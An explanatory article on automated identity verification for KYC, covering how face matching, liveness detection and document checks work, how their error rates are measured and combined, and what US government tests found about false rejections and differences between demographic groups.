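# Automated KYC and identity verification: false rejections, spoofing and the safeguards regulators require

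## What does an automated identity check do, and how are its errors measured?

Automated identity verification uses software to decide whether a person applying online is who they claim to be. Banks, payment firms and public agencies use it when the applicant never visits a branch or office. The applicant usually submits a photograph of an identity document and a selfie, and the software compares the two faces and looks for the applicant's details in databases.

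Financial firms run these checks because the law requires them to know their customers (KYC), which means identifying them and verifying their identity before or while serving them. Identity verification is one part of customer due diligence (CDD), the wider set of checks against money laundering. In the United States, the Customer Identification Program rule sets out the duty to identify customers. Public agencies often buy the same kind of software, but chiefly to stop people from obtaining benefits or personal records they aren't entitled to.

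An automated identity check can wrongly refuse a genuine applicant, who applies under their own identity, or wrongly accept an impostor, who applies under someone else's. Either error can happen at several points because the software makes several separate judgements before reaching a decision, and specialists use a different error rate for most of these points.

### From the document to the decision

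*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides an identity check into three steps. Resolution singles out one person among all those the service deals with. Validation confirms that the document is genuine and the details on it are correct. Verification confirms that the document belongs to the applicant. The guidelines are published by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for federal agencies, and private firms may also adopt them. Commercial products do not always run the steps in this order, and the guidelines do not require them to.

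Suppose a woman opens a bank account on her phone. Resolution begins when the app asks her to photograph her driving licence. Software finds the card in the frame, reads the printed text and crops out the portrait. From the licence and what she types, the firm collects her name, date of birth, address and a government identifier such as the licence number. It should collect only enough attributes to tell her apart from its other customers. The licence number distinguishes her from any customer who shares her name and date of birth.

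To validate the card, the software first checks that the layout and data fields fit that type of licence and looks for signs of tampering. If the card has a barcode or a machine-readable zone (the lines of coded characters found on passports), the software checks that the coded data match the printed data. It also tries to establish that a physical card is in front of the camera. Some security features do not show in visible light, so a check by phone may not examine every feature on the card, according to *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), which the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, wrote for laboratories that certify document-checking software. Documents with a chip allow a firmer test, because the issuer has signed the data cryptographically and a device can check the signature.

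The firm then compares the details with records. Temoshok and colleagues distinguish an authoritative source, which is the issuer or a service with direct access to the issuer's data, from a credible source, which holds information traceable to an issuer or compiled from several sources. A state motor vehicle department is authoritative for a driving licence. Their guidance also requires a search of death records. Genuine applicants with valid documents can fail at this stage because they recently moved, changed their name after marrying, or do not appear in the database the firm consults.

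A thief with a real, unaltered licence would pass every check described above, because none of them connects the licence to the person holding the phone. The app therefore asks for a selfie, and liveness detection, which the standards call presentation attack detection (PAD), checks whether a live person is in front of the camera and not a picture, screen or mask. A face matcher then compares the selfie with the portrait from the licence. To link the person to the licence without biometrics, Temoshok and colleagues also accept a code sent to a confirmed phone number or postal address, a login to an existing account, or a comparison by a trained person. They do not accept quiz questions about the applicant's history as proof of identity, though a provider may use them as a fraud signal.

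Fraud scoring usually runs alongside these checks. The signals include how long a phone account has existed, whether the number has recently moved to another device, whether the postal address has high-risk characteristics, and whether the applicant's data appear in earlier fraud reports. These signals describe circumstances more than identity, so someone who has just bought a phone and moved house will look riskier than someone who has done neither.

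Some providers also search the new selfie against the faces of existing customers to catch one person enrolling twice. Unlike in the selfie check, a false match in this one-to-many search hurts the genuine applicant, because the system wrongly links her to an account under another name. Temoshok and colleagues forbid providers from refusing an applicant over such a match until a person has reviewed it, and they give the example of twins who both apply to the same provider.

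At the end of the check, the system accepts the applicant, rejects her, or sends the case to manual review. A reviewer may look at the stored images later or meet the applicant on video. The NIST guidance describes two human roles. A proofing agent makes limited judgements, such as whether a card looks altered. A trusted referee is trained to decide cases that the standard check cannot handle, such as when an applicant's licence still shows a former name.

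In the presentation *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) rates software far above people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained. Manual review is therefore not a reliable standard for judging the software's face comparisons. Grother allows that people may do better at telling siblings apart, or at ruling out a match from a small feature that appears in only one image. A reviewer's main advantage in an identity check is probably being able to ask for another document and listen to an explanation.

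### How a face matcher reaches a yes or no

The matcher finds the face in each of two photographs, aligns it, and uses a neural network to convert it into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding. The network is trained so that two pictures of the same person tend to produce similar lists. Another routine compares the lists and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system classifies the faces as the same person, and otherwise as different people.

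Each developer uses its own scale for the score, which is not a probability. Grother ran several algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia returned 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision returned 0.4118, both of which are strong matches. A 2014 algorithm from NEC returned 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but it failed to match the photographs. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the threshold for that particular algorithm.

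Two error rates depend on where the threshold *T* lies:

- The false non-match rate, FNMR(*T*), is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below *T*.
- The false match rate, FMR(*T*), is the share of comparisons between two different people that score *T* or higher.

An example with invented scores shows how lowering the false match rate (FMR) can raise the false non-match rate (FNMR). Five pairs of images of the same person score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.48. Five pairs of different people score 0.55, 0.41, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.10. With the threshold at 0.60, the matcher rejects every impostor pair but also the genuine pair at 0.48, so FMR is zero and FNMR is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 makes the matcher accept that genuine pair but also the impostor pair at 0.55, so FMR is 20% and FNMR is zero. No threshold gets all ten right, because one impostor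 pair scores higher than one genuine pair. Scores in real systems also overlap, but far less than in this example.

The threshold is a policy choice made by whoever runs the system. Operators usually pick a tolerable false match rate and accept the false non-match rate that comes with it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plots false match rate against threshold for this purpose. A false non-match rate therefore means little unless the false match rate is given with it. In NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an online set of results for many algorithms, the false non-match figures assume a threshold that gives one false match in 100,000 comparisons. A Department of Homeland Security test used one in 10,000, as Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports. All else being equal, the same matcher would have a lower false non-match rate in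 the Homeland Security test, because its threshold is more lenient.

That test used more than 1,000 comparisons of the same person and more than 500,000 of different people. This imbalance is normal. A thousand volunteers supply about a thousand genuine selfie-and-document pairs, but each selfie can also be compared with the other 999 volunteers' documents, which makes up to 999,000 impostor pairs. Testers need that many to measure an error that happens once in 10,000 tries. Pairing strangers at random makes the matcher look more accurate than it is, because it mixes men with women and old with young. In a later Homeland Security test, the median system's error rate was 11 times higher when the impostor resembled the victim demographically, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

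Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, while image quality can improve or worsen the trade-off itself. Grother describes a "capture envelope", a range of pose, lighting, expression, sharpness and resolution within which face recognition can be expected to work. Images outside this range tend to cause false non-matches, which, as NIST explained in 2019, occur when the similarity between two photographs of one person is low. But Grother also shows that false matches can increase when faces are turned away from the camera or images are tiny and low-resolution. A firm that helps applicants take a better picture may therefore reduce one error without increasing the other. Better pictures cannot eliminate false matches, however, because NIST finds that these come mostly from real anatomical likeness and occur even with pristine portraits.

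### What each error rate counts

Much confusion in this field comes from quoting a rate without its denominator. A "false rejection rate" may be a share of people, documents or single attempts, and the three figures can differ widely for the same product.

| Rate | Counted over | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | Genuine applicants, documents or attempts | The check refuses them |
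| False acceptance rate | Fraudulent applicants, documents or attempts | The check lets them through |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Comparisons of two images of the same person | The face matcher calls them different people |
| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons of two different people | The face matcher calls them the same person |
| Document false rejection rate (DFRR) | Genuine documents | The software judges them invalid |
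| Document false acceptance rate (DFAR) | Fraudulent documents | The software judges them valid |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Genuine attempts at the camera | Liveness detection refuses them |
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Spoof attempts at the camera | Liveness detection passes them |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Impostor spoof attempts at the camera | Liveness detection and face matching together accept them |

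When one of these rates differs between groups defined by, say, sex, age or skin tone, researchers call the gap a demographic differential.

Testers use three error rates for liveness detection. BPCER is the share of genuine people it rejects. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* gives this rate separately from the match result, which shows whether liveness detection or face comparison is turning genuine people away. APCER is the share of spoofs that liveness detection accepts. Homeland Security used it to evaluate liveness products, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. IAPAR is the share of spoofs that pass both liveness detection and face comparison. It is more relevant to a bank, because a spoof must also resemble the victim to succeed. If liveness detection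 passes 10 spoofs in 100 and the matcher then rejects four of those ten, APCER is 10% and IAPAR is 6%. Both rates cover only fakes shown to a real camera, not injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds false images into the system in place of what the camera captures.

Some checks fail before the software can make a judgement. The FIDO Alliance separates failure to acquire, where the system captures no usable image of the document, from failure to extract, where it has an image but cannot get the data out. Face comparison can also fail early. Biometric Update reports that in the later Homeland Security test, some systems went wrong when cropping the portrait from the identity document, before there was anything to compare. The applicant sees the same refusal screen in every case, and the error statistics may or may not count these failures.

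Suppose software checks 1,000 genuine licences, cannot process 50 of them, and judges 45 of the other 950 invalid. Temoshok and colleagues define DFRR over processed genuine documents, which gives 45 out of 950, or 4.7%. In its test with physical documents, the FIDO Alliance also counts a genuine transaction as a false rejection if every attempt ends in a failure to acquire or extract, which gives 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5%. Both figures are valid, but the higher one is closer to what applicants experience. The matcher's FNMR can similarly understate failures if it leaves out people whose selfies or portraits never became templates.

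Error rates also depend on how many attempts an applicant gets. The FIDO Alliance measures whole transactions and allows up to five attempts in each. If software refuses a genuine document on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, only 0.8% of applicants fail three times running. Retries help forgers too. On the same assumption, a fake with a 5% chance of passing each time would have about a 14% chance over three attempts. But independence is doubtful, since a problem such as a cracked licence is present on every attempt. Grother told NIST in 2019 that a second attempt can usually correct a false negative in one-to-one matching, such as unlocking a phone. That is true of a blurred selfie, but much less likely to be true when the problem is a ten-year-old portrait on the licence.

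These component rates combine into the one that matters to the applicant, the share of genuine people the whole process rejects. Suppose the document check rejects 5% of genuine applicants, liveness detection 2% and the face matcher 1%, that the failures are independent, and that any one of them ends the application. Then 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 92.2%, get through, and the process rejects 7.8%, compared with 5% for the document check alone. Another check can stop more fraud, but it also gives every genuine applicant one more chance to fail.

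Only a test of the complete process shows how many genuine people an identity check turns away. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) ran one with the US General Services Administration, reported in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. Volunteers used their own phones, in their own surroundings, to photograph their identity cards and themselves. The researchers counted a false negative whenever a product refused a genuine person who matched their document, whether the cause was image capture, the quality check, the document check, liveness detection or the matcher. International standards call this a scenario evaluation. A technology evaluation runs an algorithm on a stored set of images, as NIST's large face recognition tests do. It is cheaper to repeat and better for comparing matchers, but it cannot show how many people a bank's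 app will turn away. Neither can a vendor's FNMR, which covers only the matcher's errors.

### What a refusal is worth as evidence

Even with accurate figures for both error rates, a firm cannot work out how likely a refused applicant is to be a fraudster unless it also knows how common fraud is among its applicants.

An identity check with low error rates can still be wrong in most of its refusals when genuine applicants far outnumber fraudulent ones. For example, using round numbers chosen for the arithmetic, if 1% of 100,000 applicants are fraudulent, a check that wrongly refuses 5% of genuine applicants and wrongly accepts 5% of fraudulent ones will refuse 4,950 genuine applicants and 950 fraudulent ones. About 84% of the 5,900 people refused are therefore genuine.

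The proportion changes quickly as fraud becomes more common:

| Fraudulent share of 100,000 applicants | Genuine applicants refused | Fraudulent applicants refused | Genuine share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,995 | 95 | 98% |
| 1% | 4,950 | 950 | 84% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 9,500 | 32% |
| 20% | 4,000 | 19,000 | 17% |

In general, if *p* is the fraudulent share of applicants, *r* the false rejection rate and *a* the false acceptance rate, both counted over applicants, then

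genuine share of refusals = (1 − *p*)*r* / [(1 − *p*)*r* + *p*(1 − *a*)].

If 1% of applicants are fraudulent, slightly more than half of refusals are still wrong even after the false rejection rate falls from 5% to 1%. Among 100,000 applicants, the check would refuse 990 of the 99,000 genuine people and 950 of the 1,000 fraudulent ones.

The same software, at the same settings, can therefore produce mostly correct refusals at a service under heavy attack and mostly mistaken ones at a local bank that few fraudsters target. Temoshok and colleagues similarly say that the effectiveness of fraud checks varies with the data and technology used and, perhaps most of all, with the applicant population. A vendor's record with one client is thus a poor guide to how many of another client's refusals will be correct. A firm that logs every refusal as a fraud prevented would claim 5,900 in the 1% case,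 when the true number is 950. It would have trouble noticing the error, because most of the people it turned away never come back to prove who they are.

If the probability of fraud was 1% before the check, a refusal still raises it to about 16%. That is ample reason to check again, but not nearly enough to report the person as a fraudster, close their other accounts or pass their name to other firms. The reason for the failure also matters, because a visibly replaced portrait justifies more suspicion than a licence the camera could not read.

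A second check can correct many false refusals if it draws on different evidence. Suppose reviewers examine all 5,900 refused applicants and make errors at the same 5% rates, independently of the software. They would clear about 4,700 of the genuine applicants and wrongly refuse about 250. They would also uphold about 900 of the 950 correct refusals and admit nearly 50 fraudulent applicants. Genuine people would then make up a little over a fifth of the final refusals, down from five-sixths. Running the same software again on the same worn licence would help much less, because it would mostly repeat the first result.

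## How often are genuine applicants rejected?

How often genuine applicants are rejected depends heavily on which product a firm has bought. In recent US government tests, the best face matchers rejected fewer than one genuine person in 100, while one document checker rejected nearly every genuine card. Figures from live services are harder to interpret because nobody knows for certain which rejected applicants were genuine.

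The most detailed test figures come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security ran at the Maryland Test Facility in 2025. The results came out in early 2026.

### How the Rally worked

The Rally had separate tracks for matching selfies to identity documents, validating documents and detecting spoofs. Vendors applied to take part and submitted packaged software, as Biometric Update's *US selfie biometrics test RIVR running, chance to dive in* explains. The department published each system's results under an alias. Vendors could choose whether to reveal their aliases, so public detail about named systems comes mostly from those that did well. That may change. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the second Rally uses tougher datasets and that the department plans to name vendors in the third.

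In the matching track, 1,632 volunteers used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The department set two standards for each measure, a "threshold" for acceptable performance and a stricter "goal" for mature products. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, an announcement by one of the winning companies, lists them:

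| Measure in the matching track | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Selfies the system could not process | 5% | 1% |
| Document images the system could not process | 5% | 1% |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 5% | 1% |
| False match rate (FMR) | 0.05% | 0.01% |

For the first three measures, the published figure is each system's worst result for any combination of phone and issuing state. *Shufti Recognised As A Top Performer in DHS RIVR 2025* (Fayyaz, 2026), an article for another successful vendor, gives the number of states as two, which makes six combinations. Suppose a matcher refuses 0.5% of genuine people in five of them and 6% in the sixth. If the groups are equal in size, its average is about 1.4%, but it fails the 5% threshold because its published figure is 6%. Scoring products by their worst result is sensible because each applicant has one phone and one licence, and a good average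 doesn't help people whose combination has a high refusal rate.

The samples are also small. Paravision's worst result for processing documents was one failure in 298 cases, with Maryland licences and the Pixel 7. Shufti's worst false non-match rate (FNMR) was 0.67%, which would be two failures in a group of that size. For two failures in 298, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 2.4%. The Rally can therefore separate good matchers from bad ones, but it cannot reliably rank the good ones by how often they reject genuine people.

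### Face matching

Ten of the 16 matching systems met every threshold, and five of those also met every goal. Biometric Update reports that three systems had a false non-match rate (FNMR) above 50%. A bank using one of these three would reject most genuine applicants at this step alone.

Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the test facility, suggested that the systems with high failure rates on all three phones might have been wrongly configured or had trouble processing the images. The failures therefore probably have little to do with telling faces apart, which makes them weaker evidence against face recognition as a technology. Genuine applicants could still be rejected, though, if a bank misconfigures its software or gives it images it handles badly.

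Results also varied widely in the department's earlier round of tests, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. Nine of 16 systems had an FNMR below 1%, while the worst matched no volunteers to their documents, according to Biometric Update. Of all errors, 55% occurred when the software tried to extract a face from the document image. An applicant may therefore keep retaking the selfie when the problem is the picture of the licence.

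### Document validation

Seven vendors entered the document track, and their results were much worse. The department tested their systems with genuine cards and with fakes that a Homeland Security investigations laboratory helped supply. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, four of the seven systems rejected too many genuine documents to meet the test's threshold, five accepted too many fakes, and only one met both thresholds.

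The department published these results under aliases too, but two vendors came forward:

| System | Genuine documents rejected (DFRR) | Fraudulent documents accepted (DFAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Incode | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Microblink | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| Unnamed system, "DVS 4" | Above 97% | Above 10% |

Incode's system rejected the fewest genuine applicants, and Microblink's was the only one to meet both thresholds. If a bank received 10,000 genuine documents and 100 fakes like those in the test, Incode's software would refuse about 60 genuine documents and accept 14 fakes, while Microblink's would refuse 315 and accept one. Microblink's would therefore refuse about 20 more genuine documents for each extra fake it stopped. That could be worthwhile for a bank that loses thousands of dollars to each fraudulent account and clears most mistaken refusals the same day, but it would be a poor choice for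 a benefits agency whose refused applicants wait weeks for money.

The unnamed system did worse than chance on these documents. It accepted less than 3% of the genuine ones and more than 10% of the fakes, so a card was more likely to pass if it was fraudulent. Software that refused 97% of documents at random would wrongly reject 97% of the genuine ones and wrongly accept 3% of the fakes, and those two error rates add up to 100%. A document checker whose error rates add up to 100% or more therefore does no better than chance. Nearly half the systems fell into that category, according to Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar announcement from the track's most successful entrant.

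Accounts differ on which states' cards the department used. Biometric Update names Maryland and California. Microblink (2026) describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC, and its webinar announcement counts "24 U.S. states", presumably including the capital. The two-state set may belong to the matching track, where Fayyaz also counts two issuing states, but these accounts do not settle the question. In the earlier round, the accuracy of document software varied with the issuing state and the phone, so if the cards came from only two states, the error rates may be quite different for a licence from Ohio. Either way, this track covered only state-issued American cards, so its figures are weak evidence of how the same products handle a Nigerian passport or a Polish identity card.

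The earlier round tested 12 document systems on 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes, but the department withheld the detailed results, so they can't supply the missing data. The department recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST later incorporated that recommendation into its guidelines.

To explain why document checking is so far behind face matching, Arun Vemury, the department's senior adviser on biometrics, points out that the US government has tested face recognition publicly for years, while developers of document and liveness software have had no comparable tests to learn from. That seems plausible, though document software also has a harder job in one respect, because every state issues its own cards and redesigns them from time to time.

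### How the errors add up

Suppose a product wrongly refuses 1% of genuine applicants at face matching, 10% at document validation and 5% at liveness detection. None of these rates is extreme. The first is the Rally's goal for matching, the second is the document threshold as Microblink reports it, and the third is the Rally's threshold for liveness detection, according to Biometric Update. If the errors are independent and one failure is enough for refusal, the share of genuine applicants who get through is

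0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.846,

so about 15.4% fail at least one step. The three rates add up to 16%, and the small difference consists of people who fail more than once.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because one cause can spoil several steps. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026), a study of liveness detection, notes that remote checks take place in uncontrolled lighting. A dark room may produce both a selfie that fails liveness detection and a blurred picture of the licence. The more these failures overlap, the fewer people fail overall. The total ranges from 10%, if everyone who fails matching or liveness detection also fails the document check, to 16%, if no one fails more than one step. The document check accounts for most of the failures throughout that range.

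Retries can make a much bigger difference, but only if the result of the second attempt does not depend on the first. With two independent attempts at each step, the failure rates fall to 0.01%, 1% and 0.25%, and only about 1.3% of genuine applicants fail overall. But if half of the first-time document failures come from something a retry cannot fix, such as a card design the software does not recognise, then 5% of all genuine applicants will fail however often they try. The total failure rate after two attempts would then be about 5.5%.

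| Assumption | Genuine applicants who fail |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no one fails more than one step | 16% |
| One attempt, independent errors | 15.4% |
| One attempt, errors fall on the same people as far as possible | 10% |
| Two attempts per step, half of document failures permanent | 5.5% |
| Two attempts per step, all errors independent | 1.3% |

The less optimistic of the two retry figures is probably more realistic, because an applicant usually retries with the same licence and phone. Someone who can use a different phone or a passport has a better chance.

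Published rates cannot always be combined in this way. For example, the FIDO Alliance counts false rejections of documents per transaction but counts failures to capture a usable image per attempt.

A complete product could meet every one of the Rally's thresholds and still reject nearly 27% of genuine applicants. That would happen if it couldn't process 5% of selfies or 5% of document portraits, had a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 5%, and its liveness detection refused 5% of genuine people and its document check 10%. This assumes that errors are independent and applicants can't retry.

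Tests of complete products and of combined components suggest losses on this scale are realistic. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) summarises a Homeland Security analysis of 3,024 combinations of document, face-matching and liveness software. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. In the General Services Administration study of five complete products, the median product accepted 85% of genuine users. SAIC is a contractor that sells testing services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that untested products fail, but the figures come from studies published by others.

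The 46% figure does not mean that the typical bank turns away half its customers, because the analysis paired every component with many others, including pairings that no sensible buyer would choose, and one very poor component lowers the success rate of every combination it appears in. The figure does help in estimating the document results that the department withheld. The analysis came out in 2025, before the Rally's results, so its components presumably came from the earlier round. In that round, more than half the face matchers recognised over 99% of volunteers, and the median passive liveness system, which needs only a picture from the user, made no errors with genuine users. If those components rejected so few people, the document checks must have rejected many. A rough calculation suggests that a typical document check refused around half of genuine cards, though medians do not multiply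 exactly and the true figure could be quite different.

### What live services can and cannot show

Banks usually measure how many applicants pass rather than how many genuine applicants are rejected, because they don't know which applicants are genuine. Laboratories can measure false rejections directly because they know that every volunteer is genuine.

Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, analysed its own worldwide data from 2021, which are now five years old. Its average pass rate was 95% for checks using face biometrics and 83% for checks in which applicants sent a selfie with their identity document, according to Biometric Update's *Global face biometrics pass rate 95 percent; Sumsub sees room for improvement*. These rates don't show how many genuine applicants were rejected, because the failures may include fraudulent ones. Assuming the face check caught every fraudulent applicant,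 it rejected about 4% of genuine applicants if 1% of all applicants were fraudulent, or about 1% if 4% were. The 12-point gap between the two methods is also ambiguous, since it could reflect image quality, the clients who chose each method or the amount of fraud they attracted.

Completion rates, the share of people who start an application and finish it, measure false rejections even less directly. People abandon applications because their passport is in another room, they dislike sending a bank a photo of their face, or a rival offers a better interest rate. Some are impostors who give up when the app asks for a selfie. None of these is a false rejection. But a genuine applicant who gives up after the app has refused her licence three times has, for practical purposes, been rejected, even if the firm records only that she left. Fayyaz, writing from the vendor's side, lists abandoned sign-ups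 among the consequences of failing to extract a face from an image.

An invented example shows how far apart the figures can be. Of 1,000 genuine people who start an application, 100 leave before taking any photos, and another 60 leave after the software rejects their photos. The remaining 840 receive a decision, and 40 of them are refused.

| What the firm counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
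| Refusals among completed checks | 40 / 840 | 4.8% |
| Refusals plus people who left after failed pictures | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Everyone who started but did not get an account | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

The middle figure is closest to the share of applicants the technology rejected. To calculate it, a firm has to log every failed image, the reason it failed, and the final decision.

Even the broadest of these counts leaves out people who never start the process. In a discussion of US Social Security benefits, Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* warns that stricter verification can exclude people who struggle with the technology or cannot get the required documents. A service's completion rate could rise if such people are deterred before they reach the first screen.

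Banks have several likely reasons to publish little about false rejections. They seldom know how many of the people they refused were genuine. They may also decline applications because of a sanctions match or a poor credit record, so their total refusals include more than failed identity checks. Publishing a very low false rejection rate can suggest to fraudsters that a bank's settings are lenient, while a high rate looks bad beside competitors that publish nothing. Vendors' figures are a poor substitute because, as SAIC points out, they may not reflect real use and are often hard to compare.

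A firm could estimate its own false rejection rate by following up a random sample of refusals. Suppose a bank receives 20,000 applications and refuses 1,000. It picks 100 of those at random and invites them to prove their identity at a branch or on a video call. Sixty turn out to be genuine, ten prove fraudulent and 30 never reply. Between 60% and 90% of the sample were therefore genuine, depending on how many of those who didn't reply were genuine. Across all 1,000 refusals, that would mean 600 to 900 genuine people were rejected. If nearly everyone the bank accepted was genuine, this is roughly 3% to 4.5% of genuine applicants, before allowing for sampling error. That range comes from the people who didn't reply, so the bank would learn more by making the second check easy to complete than by inviting a larger sample.

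## Which groups are rejected more often, and why?

No group is rejected most often by every product. In a US government test of five complete identity checks, one product rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than it rejected volunteers overall. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander people less often, and any gaps in the other three were small enough that they could be due to chance. Face matching software can show much larger gaps between groups, but mostly in false matches, which let impostors through and rarely cause genuine applicants to be rejected.

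### The General Services Administration study

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, the sign-in service for US federal websites. It wanted to know whether online identity checks would shut some groups out of public services. From August 2023 to April 2024 it recruited volunteers through colleges, non-profits, social media, survey panels and word of mouth. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* reports that the agency chose its target of 4,000 to represent five groups equally: Asian American and Pacific Islander, American Indian, Black, Hispanic and white. In the end 3,991 people completed every check. They reported their age, gender, education and income, and picked their skin tone from the Monk scale, a chart of ten shades.

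Each volunteer tried all five products in random order and never learned which ones had accepted them. Fatima and colleagues replaced the products' names with animal aliases. They counted a refusal of a genuine person at any step as a false negative. They also submitted known fraudulent transactions to check that vendors had not tuned their products to approve everyone, and excluded these transactions from the results.

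Some group will always have a higher rejection rate than the average by luck, especially when researchers look at 13 groups (five by race or ethnicity, two by gender, three by age and three by skin tone). To find out how large a gap luck could produce, Fatima and colleagues used a method called bootstrapping:

1. They drew people at random from the original sample, allowing repeats, until they had a new sample of the same size.
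2. They recalculated the false negative rate of every group and noted the largest change in any of them.
3. They did this 1,000 times and took a value near the top of the resulting range as the product's margin.
4. They called the product inequitable if any group's rate differed from the product's overall rate by more than that margin.

| Product | False negative rate | Range allowed for each group | Groups outside the range |
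|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (below) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black; darkest skin tones (above) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

Dingo's two results probably describe many of the same people, so they are closer to one finding than two. Hedgehog passed the equity test because its false negative rates were similar across groups, but every group's rate was at least 44.9%, compared with at most 15% for Marmot. An applicant's chance of being wrongly rejected therefore depended more on which of these two products they used than on which group they belonged to.

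An "equitable" product can still have sizeable gaps. Badger could have refused 7% of one group and 22% of another and still passed. The margin depends mainly on the size of the smallest groups, and only 576 people had skin in the four darkest shades. Three of the five products, Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger, had rates close to their upper limits for these people, and a fourth, Dingo, was near or over its limit. The same people used every product, so these results are not independent. They do suggest that something about these people's pictures, phones or documents caused trouble for several products.

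The results leave out everyone who gave up before finishing all five checks. Fatima and colleagues suspect that these people were less comfortable with the technology, in which case the true error rates are higher. If some groups gave up more often than others, the measured gaps between groups could be wrong too.

Biometric Update reported that Jay Meier, an executive at the face verification company FaceTec, objected that GSA is not a testing authority and had chosen firms that assemble identity checks instead of actual biometrics vendors. Because banks and agencies often buy assembled products, the study is a good guide to what applicants encounter, though not to the best available face matchers.

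These 2024 results were preliminary. GSA promised a fuller report in 2025 that would show which step rejected the most people, whether results at any step differed between groups, and whether newer or more expensive phones helped. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported the same promise from a spokesperson. As of December 2026, no such report appears to be public, and GSA has moved its announcement to an archive. It is still unclear whether Dingo's gap came from the document check, liveness detection or the face matcher.

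### Group differences in Homeland Security's tests

The Department of Homeland Security tests each step separately, making it easier to see where a gap between groups arises. In its earlier round, volunteers took two selfies on each of three phones, one under controlled conditions and one without controls. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* gives the results by group.

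No group had more than about 1% of its controlled selfies fail to process in 44 of the 48 combinations of matcher and phone. The same was true of uncontrolled selfies in 41 combinations. The median failure rate was zero for both types of selfie, but some combinations failed more often on uncontrolled selfies of men, people over 60 and people with the darkest skin.

Differences between groups in the matching step were tiny. Black participants had the highest median false non-match rate (FNMR) with controlled selfies, at 0.35%, while people aged 31 to 45 had the highest with uncontrolled selfies, at 0.19%. In a group of 500 people, 0.19% is about one person, so these figures cannot show which group a typical matcher wrongly rejects most often.

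The 2025 Rally found a gap between groups at an earlier step, when the system extracts the face from the identity document. According to Biometric Update, failure rates at this step differed between groups for a couple of vendors, while most vendors had low rates for everyone. These failures are particularly hard on applicants because they cannot change the portrait on their licence without applying for a new one.

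In the Rally, systems were also more likely to accept an impostor who was demographically similar to the person being impersonated. The median system's false match rate (FMR) rose 11-fold for such pairs. With that increase, a system that wrongly matches one random pair in 10,000 would wrongly match about one similar pair in 900. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates against similar impostors. Among the better systems, Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000, and Paravision reported fewer than one in 10,000.

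This 11-fold increase means that people of any background have less protection against an impostor of their own sex, race and approximate age, so it is not a gap between groups. A thief with several stolen licences would naturally choose the one whose photo looks most like them. Yevgeniy Sirotin, who presented both rounds of results, suggests compensating by aiming for a false match rate ten times lower against random impostors, which would cause more false rejections.

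Error rates in liveness detection can also differ between groups. Paravision says the department found higher error rates among older users for some "active" systems, which require the user to perform an action such as blinking or turning their head. Paravision was promoting a passive product, so it had a reason to highlight this result.

### Why one threshold gives unequal rates

NIST has published the most detailed figures on face matchers themselves. The main finding of its 2019 report on demographic effects was that groups differed much more in false positives than in false negatives. The false positive gaps appeared in many, but not all, of the algorithms NIST tested. According to Grother's summary of the findings, false match rates were higher for women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young.

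NIST now keeps a running table of results for newer algorithms, last updated in March 2025. The table sorts people into 50 groups, using five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. To measure false matches, NIST compares good portraits of two different people from the same group. It sets one threshold for each algorithm to give an overall false match rate of three in 100,000.

The rates for individual groups can be very far from that overall figure. Grother's example is a March 2023 algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics:

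| People compared with others from their own group | Approximate false match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
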